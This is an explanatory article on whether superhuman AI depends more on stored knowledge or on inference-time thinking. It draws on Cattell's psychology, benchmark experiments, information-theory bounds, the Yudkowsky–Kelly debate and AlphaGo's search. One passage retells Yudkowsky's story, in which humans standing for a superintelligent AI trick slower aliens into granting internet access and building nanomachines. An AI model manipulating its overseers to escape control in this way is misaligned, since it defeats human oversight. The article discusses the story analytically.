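# Does superhuman AI need more knowledge or more thinking? The evidence and the forecasts that depend on it

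## What "knowledge" and "thinking" mean, and why forecasters ask which is scarcer

A computer system can solve a hard problem because it already holds the answer or because it works the answer out when asked. Knowledge is the information relevant to a task that a system has before the task begins, either learned during training or stored in data it can consult. Thinking is the computation the system does on a particular problem after receiving it, such as writing out a chain of reasoning or searching through possible moves in a game. Engineers also call this inference-time or test-time compute. Most real problems require both. As AI systems surpass humans in more fields, forecasters have to ask which of the two limits these systems in order to predict their cost, speed and timing.

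A model can fix a faulty program by finding an existing repair or by studying the code and deriving one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on faulty programs from SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. In the original version of the test, the files include each program's change history, which can contain the repair that human programmers made. When the researchers deleted the history and blocked most internet access, the model's success rate at a high effort setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The model ran each task only once per setting, so a few points of that drop could be luck. It still derived a working repair for more than half of the programs, but for some of the others it had apparently depended on finding one.

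### From a theory of human ability to a measurement

The psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a similar distinction in a 1943 paper, dividing adult mental capacity into "fluid" and "crystallized" ability. Fluid ability is a general power to see relations between things, whether new or familiar. Cattell thought it grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field, which were built up by fluid ability but no longer depend on it. In a 1941 letter, he compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living coral once reached.

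Brown (2016), who went through the two men's correspondence in *Hebb and Cattell*, traces much of this theory to the neuropsychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had already separated "direct intellectual power" from its lasting products, which he called "a store of solutions, so to speak, for common problems". Cattell's paper credits Hebb with two thirds of the theory, though later in life Cattell maintained that he had reached it independently.

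With people, psychologists have to infer the two abilities from patterns in test scores. With a machine, an experimenter can simply turn the thinking down. That is the idea behind an essay of March 2025, "Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence", which Owen Cotton-Barratt published in his newsletter *Strange Cities*. He defines a system's crystallized intelligence as the performance it reaches with only a small amount of thinking, and its fluid intelligence as the improvement over that baseline when it uses its full capacity to think. If P(c) is the system's score when it may spend computation c on each problem, then:

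- crystallized intelligence = P(small c)
- fluid intelligence = P(full c) − P(small c)

Knowledge and crystallized intelligence are therefore different. An encyclopaedia contains knowledge, but it has no score until something uses it to take a test. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives graduate-level science scores for Qwen3 4B, a small open model whose reasoning users can switch on and off. The model scores 41.7 with reasoning off and 55.9 with it on. On this test, its crystallized intelligence is 41.7 points and its fluid intelligence is the 14.2 points that reasoning adds.

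Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, made the same subtraction for 15 open models, none of them large by current standards, on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They prompted each model to answer immediately, then to reconsider its answer step by step. Reconsidering raised scores by an average of 19.0 points in mathematics but lowered them by 3.0 points in political science. It can lower scores because it changes some right answers to wrong ones as well as correcting wrong ones. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), corrections added 13.8 points and new errors took away 17.7, so its measured fluid intelligence was slightly below zero.

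The result of this subtraction can be misleading. In the same experiment, thinking added 5.4 points to the score of a model with 8 billion parameters and 1.3 points to that of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. This doesn't mean the smaller model reasons better, because the larger one scored higher in both modes and, starting at 81.1%, had fewer mistakes to fix. The baseline can also include more thinking than the definition allows. In tests for *TaxoBench* (2026), which concerns AI research assistants, Qwen3.8-Max still produced an average of 3,791 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning at its lowest setting, compared with 12,797 at a high one.

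### How a language model gets each

A language model is a large network of weights that takes in text and predicts the next token. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when engineers run an enormous body of text through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Facts and common methods help with prediction, so traces of both end up in the weights. Researchers call the facts stored there parametric knowledge.

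How much a model knows depends on its size as well as on the amount of text it is trained on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares two models pretrained on almost the same amount of text, 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for V4-Flash. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. Before any further training, V4-Pro scored 55.2% on a set of short factual questions and V4-Flash scored 30.1%. Their scores were closer on a collection of reasoning puzzles (87.5% and 86.9%) and a set of mathematics problems (64.5% and 57.4%). The extra capacity seems to have helped most with facts, although the puzzles may just be too easy to tell the two models apart.

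A language model produces each token with a forward pass, in which it processes the text so far once, layer by layer. V4-Pro uses the same 61 layers whether the question is the capital of France or an open problem in number theory. A model that must begin its answer immediately can use only this small, nearly fixed amount of computation, so people usually use a single forward pass to illustrate crystallized intelligence in language models.

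A model can get around the limit by writing before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so later steps can use earlier intermediate results. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of working runs about ten thousand forward passes before it begins its answer. This working is called a chain of thought, and models trained to use it well are called reasoning models. They learn this mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of working that earned a high score more likely.

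Developers can also train a model to think more or less on request. DeepSeek trained versions of V4 with different length penalties, then combined them into one model with three modes, ranging from quick replies to maximum effort. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a setting in V4's successor that lets users trade cost against accuracy. Raising this setting from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens, according to the figures in *Exstill*.

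Lookup tools add knowledge without further training. A model with access to a search engine or a company's files can fetch a fact that its weights lack. The fetched text counts as knowledge because it existed before the task began, but finding it takes thinking. In the software tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol read the recorded repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at high effort. Part of the apparent gain from harder thinking therefore came from better searching.

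### When a problem is new

A problem is novel for a given system if its solution is neither in the system's training data nor in any source the system can consult. The same question can be novel for one model and not for another, and outsiders often cannot tell which. One clue is how many tokens the model uses to answer. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, has questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. During preparations for *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on low effort correctly answered two questions from the 2025 competition in about 10 tokens each, too few to contain any hidden reasoning. For the questions in the same positions in the 2026 competition, held after the documented end of its training data, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. *The Price of Thinking* treats the contrast as a sign that the model recalled the 2025 answers,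 but not as proof, which is sensible because the questions differed and there were only two cases.

Solving a novel problem usually takes existing knowledge. A mathematician who proves a new theorem, for example, relies on hundreds of old ones. So even on a novel problem, a system can fail because it lacks a needed fact or because it cannot put the facts together, and the two failures need different remedies.

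### Bottlenecks, substitutes and complements

The bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise performance most, and it can change as a system improves. Consider a system that solves a problem only if it has the needed facts and reasons correctly from them. If these have independent probabilities k and t, its success rate is k × t. In the invented example below, the developers improve the system's thinking but not its knowledge.

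| Stage | Holds the facts (k) | Reasons correctly (t) | Success rate | With 10 points more knowledge | With 10 points more thinking | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 20% | 10% | 12% | 15% | Thinking |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25% | 30% | 30% | Neither |
| Late | 50% | 80% | 40% | 48% | 45% | Knowledge |

The system's knowledge is no worse than it was at the start, but it has become the bottleneck because better thinking made each additional fact more useful. Inputs that raise each other's value like this are complements.

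Inputs are substitutes when one can do the work of the other. Suppose that the system succeeds if it remembers the answer or, failing that, derives it. Its success rate is then 1 − (1 − k)(1 − t). With knowledge (k) at 50% and thinking (t) at 20%, the system succeeds 60% of the time. Ten more points of thinking raise that to 65%, and ten more points of knowledge raise it to 68%, so the advice for the early stage reverses and improving the stronger input helps more. A forecaster who has measured both abilities perfectly can still name the wrong bottleneck by misjudging how they combine. In practice, ten points of knowledge also has no set price, so a fair comparison would measure how much each ability improves for the same money or the same year of work.

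The history of GPT models is a rough example of a moving bottleneck. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rated two of them on ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which builds on Cattell's scheme, with up to ten points for each. GPT-4 (2023) got 8 for general knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, while GPT-5 (2025) got 9 and 7. Reasoning was an obvious gap in GPT-4, and most of it had closed by GPT-5. Both models got 0 for storing new information over the long term, so one of the worst remaining weaknesses in 2025 was gaining knowledge after training. The general knowledge score covers only what a well-educated adult can be expected to know, and systems that are to surpass experts may need a great deal of knowledge that no such adult has.

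The bottleneck also varies from one problem to the next. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, at low and high effort on 160 problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. High effort raised the model's accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the problems that people found hardest, but brought no advantage on the easiest third.

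### Two imagined systems

Cotton-Barratt separates the two abilities by imagining systems that take each to an extreme, which he calls conceivable but unrealistic. One reasons about as well as the best language models of early 2025, or a little better, but its training data contain everything that civilization would know after a few hundred more years of progress. Using it would be like having a more advanced society's library. Its users could ask for a cure or an engineering method and get an answer that no living expert could give, without the model having to reason exceptionally well.

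The other system would outscore every human on a broad range of reasoning tests, with an IQ of perhaps 300 if the scale still means anything that high, but it would have only the knowledge available in about 600 AD. It would be superb at riffing on ideas and at long chains of inference, but it would not know any of the standard answers, including many that schoolchildren know today. It stays a naive genius if it starts afresh in every session, but if it can store its conclusions and build on them, it begins to produce its own knowledge, which starts the self-improvement loops the essay goes on to describe.

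Cotton-Barratt concedes that knowledge and thinking are harder to separate in real systems. Thinking uses stored concepts and rules of thumb, so a system with better concepts gets further with the same computation. Reinforcement learning also blurs the line, because it teaches a model how to reason and stores that skill in the weights with everything else the model has learned. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead draws the boundary by how much a model must transform information to reach an answer, and places tasks along a continuum because most need both retrieval and reasoning. It also points to evidence that a model can hold the relevant facts and still fail to apply them. Subtracting the fast score from the full score is workable because it doesn't require deciding what counts as recall inside the network, but for the same reason, forecasters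 can't use it to explain why a model gets a particular fast score.

The distinction still matters for predictions. If thinking is the scarcer input, performance should improve with more computation. Owners of an existing model could get more out of it by paying for longer runs, and the first superhuman results would probably be slow, expensive and concentrated among those with the most chips. If knowledge is scarcer, longer runs soon stop helping, and progress has to wait for data and for experiments that can't be rushed. Once a system has learned what was missing, though, every copy of it can use the lesson at little extra cost. The answer could well differ by field, with thinking scarcer in mathematics and knowledge scarcer in medicine, and a single date for "superhuman AI" would then hide those differences.

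## What argument alone shows: where thinking can replace knowledge and where it cannot

Some differences between fields follow from the problems themselves, so a forecaster can work them out without testing any AI system. They depend on where the information needed to settle the answer can be found. In chess and pure mathematics, the rules contain it. By contrast, a system cannot deduce a stranger's birthday if it has never come across the date. Some other problems let a system guess and then check. Most of science is harder to place, and people still disagree about how much a very intelligent reasoner could infer from existing observations.

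### Problems that fix their own answers

A chess position and the rules of the game determine which moves are best. A player with unlimited time could find one by following every line of play to its end, without ever having seen a game. Similarly, if a statement has a proof from a given set of axioms, a program that lists every string of symbols in order of length and checks whether each is a proof will eventually find it. (Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, and the program would search forever on those.) Problems like these already contain all the information needed to solve them, but further knowledge can greatly reduce the computation required.

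Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves in every position, which is roughly typical, and wants to look six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. There are 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play to consider. If the player knows from experience that only 3 moves in each position are worth considering, the number falls to 3⁶, or 729. This knowledge cuts the work by a factor of ten at each move, and so by a factor of a million over six moves. The player could instead use it to look further ahead. Searching 18 moves deep with 3 candidates in each position takes about 387 million lines, which is still fewer than the 729 million needed to search six moves deep without that knowledge.

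The amount of computation that knowledge saves therefore grows with the number of steps a problem needs. The same experience that cuts computation by a factor of ten when looking one move ahead cuts it by a factor of a million when looking six moves ahead.

The player's shortlist also has to include the best move. A player who wrongly dismisses that move won't find it by searching the other moves more deeply. If the shortlist includes the right move 95% of the time at each step, and the errors are independent, it will include every move in the right line 74% of the time over six moves but only 40% of the time over eighteen. The player can correct these errors by thinking longer and going back to the dismissed moves, but this brings back the searching that the shortlist was meant to avoid.

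For proofs, the gap between possible and practical is even wider. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ different 100-symbol strings. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. Mathematicians succeed because they know earlier theorems and have a sense of which methods tend to work. Much of this knowledge came from earlier thinking, so a system that lacks it could recreate it with enough computation.

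### Guessing and checking

Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A verifier is any reliable way to tell whether a proposed answer is right, such as a program that checks proofs. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
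|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it within 1,000 attempts. If more knowledge makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, the system needs only 100 attempts for the same chance. In general, when each attempt has a small probability p of success, about 1/p attempts give a 63% chance of solving the problem and about 3/p give a 95% chance. Thinking and knowledge are good substitutes in such cases, and a developer can buy whichever is cheaper.

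If p = 0, more attempts don't help. A language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a small enough probability has the same effect. Someone typing letters at random would need about 2 × 10²⁸ attempts, on average, to produce a particular sequence of 20 letters.

An average success rate can also hide problems that a system never solves. Suppose a system succeeds on 1% of its attempts across 100 problems. If p is 0.01 for every problem, 100 attempts at each will solve about 63 of them. If the system always solves one problem and never solves the others, the same 100 attempts at each will solve only one. Attempts by one model often share the same misconception, so a forecaster who puts an average into the formula is likely to expect too much from repetition.

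Without a verifier, most of the benefit disappears. A thousand attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of being right, produce on average one right answer and 999 wrong ones. Picking one at random succeeds 0.1% of the time, the same as making a single attempt. The system can instead choose its most common answer, but this works reliably only if each attempt is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. More attempts make success more likely if 30% give the right answer and 20% give the most common wrong one, but less likely if those percentages are swapped.

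When the verifier is imperfect, better guesses are worth more than additional ones. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If each guess has a probability p = 0.001 of being right, the verifier accepts about ten wrong answers for each right one, and extra attempts don't improve that ratio. Raising p to 0.01 lowers it to about one wrong answer for each right one.

Verifiers also differ in where their verdicts come from. A proof checker computes its verdict from the rules, so it adds no information and usually takes little time. A laboratory test adds information about the world that was in neither the problem nor the system. The same formula covers both, but an attempt that needs a laboratory may take weeks.

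### Facts that reasoning cannot reach

The birthday example has a mathematical version. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) proves a limit on what thinking can do for questions about "arbitrary facts". In the paper's definition, each question c has m possible answers. The correct answer, A, is equally likely to be any of them, and the answers to other questions give no clue to it.

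The proof treats thinking as work done on the output of a fixed model. A thinking procedure may send the model as many queries as it likes and choose each one in light of the earlier replies. It then computes a final answer, R, from the transcript of the exchange, T. This description covers a long chain of thought as well as a vote among many separate attempts. The procedure may even read the probabilities that the model gives to different answers. Since everything it sees comes from the model, the truth can influence the final answer by only one route:

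A (the truth) → trained model → T (the transcript) → R (the final answer)

The first arrow stands for training, which may have left a trace of the fact in the model's weights. To measure how much of the truth gets through, Zhao and colleagues use mutual information. I(A; X) is the average number of bits of uncertainty about A that someone loses by learning X. A standard theorem called the data-processing inequality shows that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Applied to this chain, it gives:

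I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; model | c)

The last term doesn't depend on the number of queries or the length of the reasoning, so a model that writes a million tokens before answering has the same ceiling as one that answers at once.

Another standard result, Fano's inequality, turns the ceiling on information into a minimum error rate. With information measured in bits:

Probability of error ≥ 1 − (I(A; model | c) + 1) / log₂ m

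For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. If the training data contained nothing about the date, the model has zero bits of information about it, and Fano's inequality gives an error rate of at least 88%. The true rate is higher because the model can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Fano's bound is lower because it also covers models with partial information.

Because the formula counts "I don't know" as an error, it also implies that a model's minimum rate of false answers rises if it answers more questions without having any more information. In the birthday example, a model that answers 20% of the questions must give false answers to at least 8% of all such questions, and one that answers 90% must give false answers to at least 78%. Zhao and colleagues use this to help explain why longer thinking led several of the fourteen models in their experiments, covered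 in a later section, to make more false statements. They found by observation, not from the theorem, that longer thinking makes a model more willing to answer.

The most important assumption is that the model cannot look anything up or run an experiment. If it can, the ceiling becomes the combined information in the model and the outside source, which may be much higher. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find. With the tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and false answers rose by more than 10 points.

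A verifier can also be an outside source of information. Someone who only thinks about a stranger's four-digit phone code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, but will get in within 10,000 attempts if they can keep trying codes on the phone, because each rejected code gives them a little information.

The other assumptions concern the questions. The possible answers are rarely all equally likely, and a model can do well without specific information by choosing the most probable one. Facts are also connected, so a model can often estimate a person's year of birth from the year they left school. Most test questions also mix recall with reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues apply their ceiling only to the missing facts. In chess, the position determines the answer, so there is no uncertainty for more information to remove. The general form of their formula then gives a minimum error rate below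 zero, which rules nothing out. Their proof also can't show how much information a particular model has about a particular question, so researchers have to measure that by experiment.

### How much can a reasoner infer from little data?

Laws of nature have to be learned from observation because they don't follow from definitions. Unlike arbitrary facts, though, they are fairly simple and affect almost everything, so even ordinary observations may contain some trace of them. In 2008, two writers drew opposite conclusions about what this would mean for a superintelligent AI. The later discussion of forecasts covers the positions of the economist Robin Hanson and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the same question.

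Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes its case through a short story. In a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The pattern stops after a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived. They form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell. After years of work, scientists have two leading theories. The grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may show a cellular automaton, a system of cells that change according to fixed rules.

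Ten years after the first grid, a second one arrives and supports the theory of five dimensions. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and by the fifth, the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will receive. The grids are frames of a video from a slower and less intelligent species. Humans eventually learn enough to trick these aliens into giving them internet access and mixing the contents of some vials, which build tiny machines. All of this takes half a billion years for the humans but three days for the aliens. The humans in the story stand for a superintelligent AI, and the aliens stand for us.

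Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, though perhaps ranked below Newton's mechanics. His argument has three premises:

- Each new bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. This is a real limit, but it leaves a lot of room. In the best case, 500 bits could pick out one theory from 2⁵⁰⁰ equally likely ones.
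- The laws of physics are simple "in an absolute sense", so they don't take many bits to specify.
- A good enough reasoner would get much closer to the limit than humans do. The ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could calculate, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, and adjusts the weights as data come in.

Solomonoff induction would need infinite computing power, and Yudkowsky offers it only as a measure of how much could be inferred from the data. He is answering people who point out that inference has a limit and then assume that the limit must be close to what humans achieve. He is right on that narrow point, because the existence of a limit doesn't show where it lies.

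The apple is a poor example, however. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), written by a computational physicist, shows that the frames fit many other theories equally well. The ground might pull on every object with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. A video of two falling apples would even seem to count against Newton, since the apples don't visibly move towards each other. At half a metre apart, the gravitational pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance shielded from the wind. After the first twenty frames, more frames would add almost no new information.

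The essay includes pictures of an apple and some grass for readers to study, and the physicist later reveals that both are computer-generated. The programs that made them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. If two worlds with different laws produce identical frames, the frames carry no information about which world is real. A reasoner can still prefer one, but only because it considered that one more likely before seeing the frames.

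Several readers replied that Yudkowsky had this prior preference in mind. One argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when written as an equation, though much harder to simulate, so a superintelligence might consider it from the start. The physicist doubted this for a reasoner that had seen three pictures and had none of Einstein's evidence about light. Another reader pointed out that a theory has to account for the pixels as well as the apple. It must include a camera, a planet and the existence of apples, which take far more bits to describe than the law of gravity. A reasoner that favours simplicity might therefore choose stranger laws that make the rest of the description shorter.

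Enough thinking could produce general relativity as a hypothesis, because that requires only mathematics, but having reason to believe it requires observations that would have been different if the theory were false. In his apple example, Yudkowsky claims only that a mind could think of the theory. That claim is easier to defend but less useful for forecasting, because a theory on a very long list of candidates doesn't help anyone build anything. His story also depends on new data more than its moral suggests. In it, a civilization full of Einsteins spends years unable to choose between two theories, until the first 128 bits of the second grid rule out the leading versions of one.

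Computation is a separate obstacle. There are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ strings of 500 bits, so a reasoner cannot find even a law that short by testing them one by one. It needs some knowledge of which ideas are promising, just as the chess player does.

In 2022, the organizer of a contest tested this on a small scale by posting an unexplained binary file and asking readers of the forum *LessWrong* to work out what had produced it. According to *alien message contest solution*, readers solved it in two days, although he had allowed two weeks. The file came from a short program that repeatedly took two numbers, x and y, and replaced them with xy + 1, x − y and y − x. The organizer counted the result as "one point for the power of intelligence", but admitted that he had made the puzzle too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, and the file recorded everything the program did, whereas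 scientists usually see only a small part of a much larger system.

*Challenge* later posed a harder puzzle and said that a solution would come as a shock, although the program behind the puzzle was of similar length and used only basic operations. The organizer of the first contest pointed out that a cryptographic random number generator would make such a puzzle nearly impossible to solve. The generator's output looks like noise to anyone without the key, even though a short program produces every bit. A file can therefore contain enough information to identify its source even when no reasoner with a realistic amount of computing power could find that source.

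### Kelly's objection: discovery waits for experiments

Four months after Yudkowsky's story, the technology writer Kevin Kelly published the essay *Thinkism* (2008) on his blog in response to predictions that a superintelligent AI would solve protein folding within hours, order some proteins by email and have working nanotechnology a few days later. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone is enough to solve a problem. He expects very little to happen the day after such an AI appears.

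Kelly argues first that the data needed for many important discoveries don't exist yet. No intelligence could work out how cells age by reading all the published research, he says, because the research doesn't contain the answer. He also says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Second, he argues that collecting the data takes time, however intelligent the researcher is. Cells grow and divide at their own pace, and although a computer can simulate a cell quickly, scientists still have to check the simulation against real cells. Kelly accepts that a superintelligent AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would, but he denies that the results would be instant.

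In his first claim, Kelly treats the missing facts of biology like the stranger's birthday. If existing research contains no information that separates the true theory of ageing from its rivals, then no amount of thinking about that research will identify the true one. The logic is sound, but the premise is empirical and Kelly gives no evidence for it. A large body of research could contain clues spread across papers that nobody has read together. The remark about physicists is too strong, since better reasoners could find new explanations for existing collider data.

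Yudkowsky's side later conceded part of the second claim. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an undated page that accompanies his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares research to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast. Likewise, if thinking takes up two thirds of a research project and waiting for experiments takes up the rest, faster thinking can make the project at most three times as fast.

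Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the waiting isn't fixed, because a better thinker needs fewer and shorter experiments. They suggest several ways to save time:

- look for the answer in old observations
- find a faster test that is equally reliable
- run many cheap, less reliable tests in parallel
- combine several experiments into one and use extra thinking to untangle the results
- build something that will work whichever theory is true

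Only the first of these answers the question without new data. The next three still need new data but get it sooner. The last avoids needing an answer, which is possible only when a single design can cover all the likely answers. Their list therefore weakens Kelly's claim about time more than his claim about missing data.

Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples are less dramatic than their argument. Improved methods sped up the final stage of the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early but still took about 13 years. The eclipse observations that tested Einstein's general relativity came in 1919, several years after the theory, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this delayed nothing because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. This is a good example of thinking getting more out of old data, but those data came from centuries of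 precise astronomy, a kind of evidence the webcam didn't provide.

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Thinking can answer a scientific question if existing observations already favour the true answer over its rivals and the computation needed to show this is feasible. Thinking can sometimes also reveal whether the observations are sufficient. If a reasoner can construct two theories that fit every known observation but predict different results for some new test, it has shown that the existing data aren't enough and has found an experiment that would help. Kelly's claim about ageing amounts to saying that biology has many such pairs of theories. That seems likely for something as complicated as a living cell, but his essay doesn't identify any.

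## Board games: trading training against search

A chess or Go player with unlimited time could find the best move from the rules alone, but actual programs have only seconds or minutes per move and compensate with what they learned beforehand. Researchers can train such a program for longer, or let it search for longer, and then have it play thousands of games to measure how much each change improves its play.

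### How AlphaGo used knowledge to guide its search

Go offers about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can follow every line of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, reduced the work with two neural networks. A policy network gives every legal move a probability, so the search can ignore most moves. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

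AlphaGo's knowledge is stored in the weights of its policy and value networks. DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human expert's move in 57% of positions it had not seen. The policy network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind trained the value network on further games of this kind. One forward pass of the value network judged a position almost as accurately as playing out complete games from it with the improved policy network, using 15,000 times less computation.

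AlphaGo does its thinking with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one line at a time. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, has a simpler version of the search and a single network that does both jobs. To choose a move, it repeats three steps, 1,600 times in about 0.4 seconds during training:

1. Start from the current position and follow the tree downwards, choosing the move with the highest score at each position.
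2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet, add it and run the network on it once. The network returns a probability for each possible next move and a value for the position, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).
3. Go back up the line. For every move along it, add one to the number of visits and update the average of the values found beyond that move.

The program then favours the move with the most visits. The score in the first step is:

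Score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value the search has found for the move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and c is a constant. "Total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves available in that position. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P and a low N.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, for a score of 0.16. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.05, but its larger bonus brings its score to 0.25. The search therefore visits B next. If that visit returns a value of −0.6, B's score drops to 0.09 and the search goes back to A. If it returns +0.8, B's score rises to 0.37 and the search keeps exploring it, so the search can find a good move even when the network underrated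 it.

AlphaGo played better when the weaker of two policy networks guided its search. The stronger network, which had also trained by playing against itself, beat the one trained only on human moves more than 80% of the time. Silver and colleagues presume that the weaker network guided the search better because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network had learned to concentrate on a single one.

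### How search results become training data

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and saw no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained it entirely on games against itself. At every turn, the program searched and then recorded what share of its visits had gone to each move. At the end of the game, it also recorded who had won. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce this quantity:

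Loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term compares the network's value for a position, v, with the actual result, z. The second compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the search's shares of visits, π, and is smallest when the two agree. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.)

If the network gave move B a probability of 10% and the search made 60% of its visits to B, training pushes the network's probability towards 60% in that position and similar ones. The next search then ranks B near the top from the start and can use its time to look further ahead. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a slower or larger system so that it gives similar answers with less computation. AlphaGo Zero repeatedly distils its own search into its network, and each improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better training targets.

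Human knowledge was a convenient starting point for Go programs, but not a necessary one. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

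The rules of Go were AlphaGo Zero's only outside source of information. They determined which moves were legal and who had won, and everything else it knew about the game came from its own earlier computation. It rediscovered standard corner sequences and came to prefer some that professionals had never played. Surprisingly, it was slow to understand ladders, long chases across the board that human beginners learn almost at once. A person can follow a ladder one forced move at a time, which is perhaps easier than learning to recognize the outcome at a glance, as the network had to.

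*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the training games. The two programs then played a 100-game match with a minute per move, and AlphaZero lost none of the games.

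### What search adds to a trained network

Programmers compare game-playing programs by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their results. If one player is d points above another, its expected share of the points is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

DeepMind trained the final version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days. Its rating was 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when it simply played the move to which the network gave the highest probability. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of the time, and the difference of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Nobody could check that figure by playing, and it depends on a chain of results against programs of intermediate strength.

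AlphaGo Zero's network was still strong without search. It was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which searched using 176 graphics processors, and 684 points below the version that beat Lee Sedol. Knowledge alone took AlphaGo Zero roughly to the level of the first program to beat a professional, and search took it far beyond any human. But that knowledge came from searching during training, so the rating without search doesn't show what the program could have learned if it had never searched.

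The gap is smaller in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) rated AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, with 400 rounds of search per move and without search.

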